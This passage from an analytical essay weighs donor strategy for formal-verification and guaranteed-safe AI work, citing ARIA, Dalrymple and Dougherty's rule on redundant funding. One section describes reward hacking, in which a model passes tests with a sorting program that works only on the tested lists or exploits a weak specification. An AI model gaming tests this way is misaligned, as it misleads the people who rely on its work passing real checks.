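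AI might also make specifications faster to write. If waiting two years cut the work on the water company's specification from three years to one, the guarantee would be ready at the same time, probably at a lower cost. Waiting is better only if AI saves more time than is spent waiting. Such savings seem plausible for drafting formal text and finding gaps in it, but less so for negotiations between residents and a water company, or for training assessors whom a regulator can trust. A donor who accepts the case for waiting should therefore delay spending on proof and perhaps on drafting, but not on the slow work with people and institutions.

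Short timelines complicate this advice. Dalrymple expects AI to change society sooner than the original plan assumed, and gives this as a reason to work on software, where results come faster than in physical infrastructure. If the danger arrives in two years, a specification that takes three years will be too late, however neglected it is. A narrower one, such as a list of connections that an AI agent may open, might be ready in time. The best choice depends on the forecast, so donors as a group could reasonably fund both kinds.

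### Training tasks for stronger models

Work on verification can also make AI systems more capable, because AI labs train models on machine-checked proofs. ARIA intends to publish its tools and examples so that labs can train models on them. Dalrymple calls this "a win-win" in the ARIA interview, because models trained on the tools would get better at proving properties with them, making the tools more valuable.

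Dalrymple also sees an advantage for alignment. A model trained to pass ordinary tests can learn to pass them without doing the job properly, which is known as reward hacking. For example, it might write a sorting program that returns the right answer only for the lists in the tests. A kernel accepts only a proof that the program sorts every list correctly, so this trick fails.

A donor worried about dangerous AI has reason to object, because training that improves a model's reasoning about programs may also help it find weaknesses in them. Ammann acknowledges that better bug-finding helps attackers and defenders about equally. If safety funding speeds up the development of stronger models, the harm could outweigh the benefit of the verified software.

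One answer to the objection is that ARIA's examples will add little to what the laboratories already have, since AlphaProof had a vast supply of formal problems before ARIA offered any. But if the examples add little to a model's ability to attack software, they probably also add little to its ability to verify software. Dalrymple expects them to be very valuable to the laboratories, and the objection is more serious if he is right.

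A better answer is that defenders can use the added ability in a way that attackers can't. When someone fixes one bug, an attacker can look for the next, but a proof can rule out a whole class of bugs at once. The benefit depends on whether people install the verified software, so ARIA's support for adoption matters more here than the number of training examples it releases.

The kernel also prevents only one kind of reward hacking. A model can still earn full credit for a useless program if the specification is weak, as in the ladder example. Training on many such tasks could teach a model to look for requirements missing from a specification. ARIA would therefore do better to release a few carefully checked specifications than a large collection of doubtful ones.

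### Dougherty's rule

At the end of 2025, Quinn Dougherty renamed a newsletter on guaranteed safe AI and narrowed its subject to formal methods for AI security. Dougherty still liked the 2024 framework but found it rather like science fiction, and thought the word "guarantee" misdescribed a defence made of several imperfect layers. Dougherty saw more to gain from work that is obvious, fairly easy and uncontroversial but "not done by default".

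The last condition tests whether funding is redundant. ARIA's machine-learning award no longer met it once Dalrymple expected companies to develop the same capabilities. A new general-purpose prover for Lean would not meet it either. A specification for isolating AI agents meets it for now, as does an independent attempt to break such a specification, although a laboratory that feared theft of its models might eventually pay for both.

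The other conditions are more debatable. They favour a verified sandbox over a model of how a water-treatment plant affects people downstream, although the model is harder to build and may be even more neglected. That preference might be reasonable for a small donor who needs results soon, but a public agency that can wait ten years has less reason to share it, since few others will pay for difficult work with no customer.

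The test also depends on a forecast of what companies will do, which can change quickly. ARIA was inviting applications for its £18 million award in June 2025 and had cancelled the award by the end of November. A donor who uses Dougherty's rule could pay in stages and check before each payment whether a company has started doing the same work.
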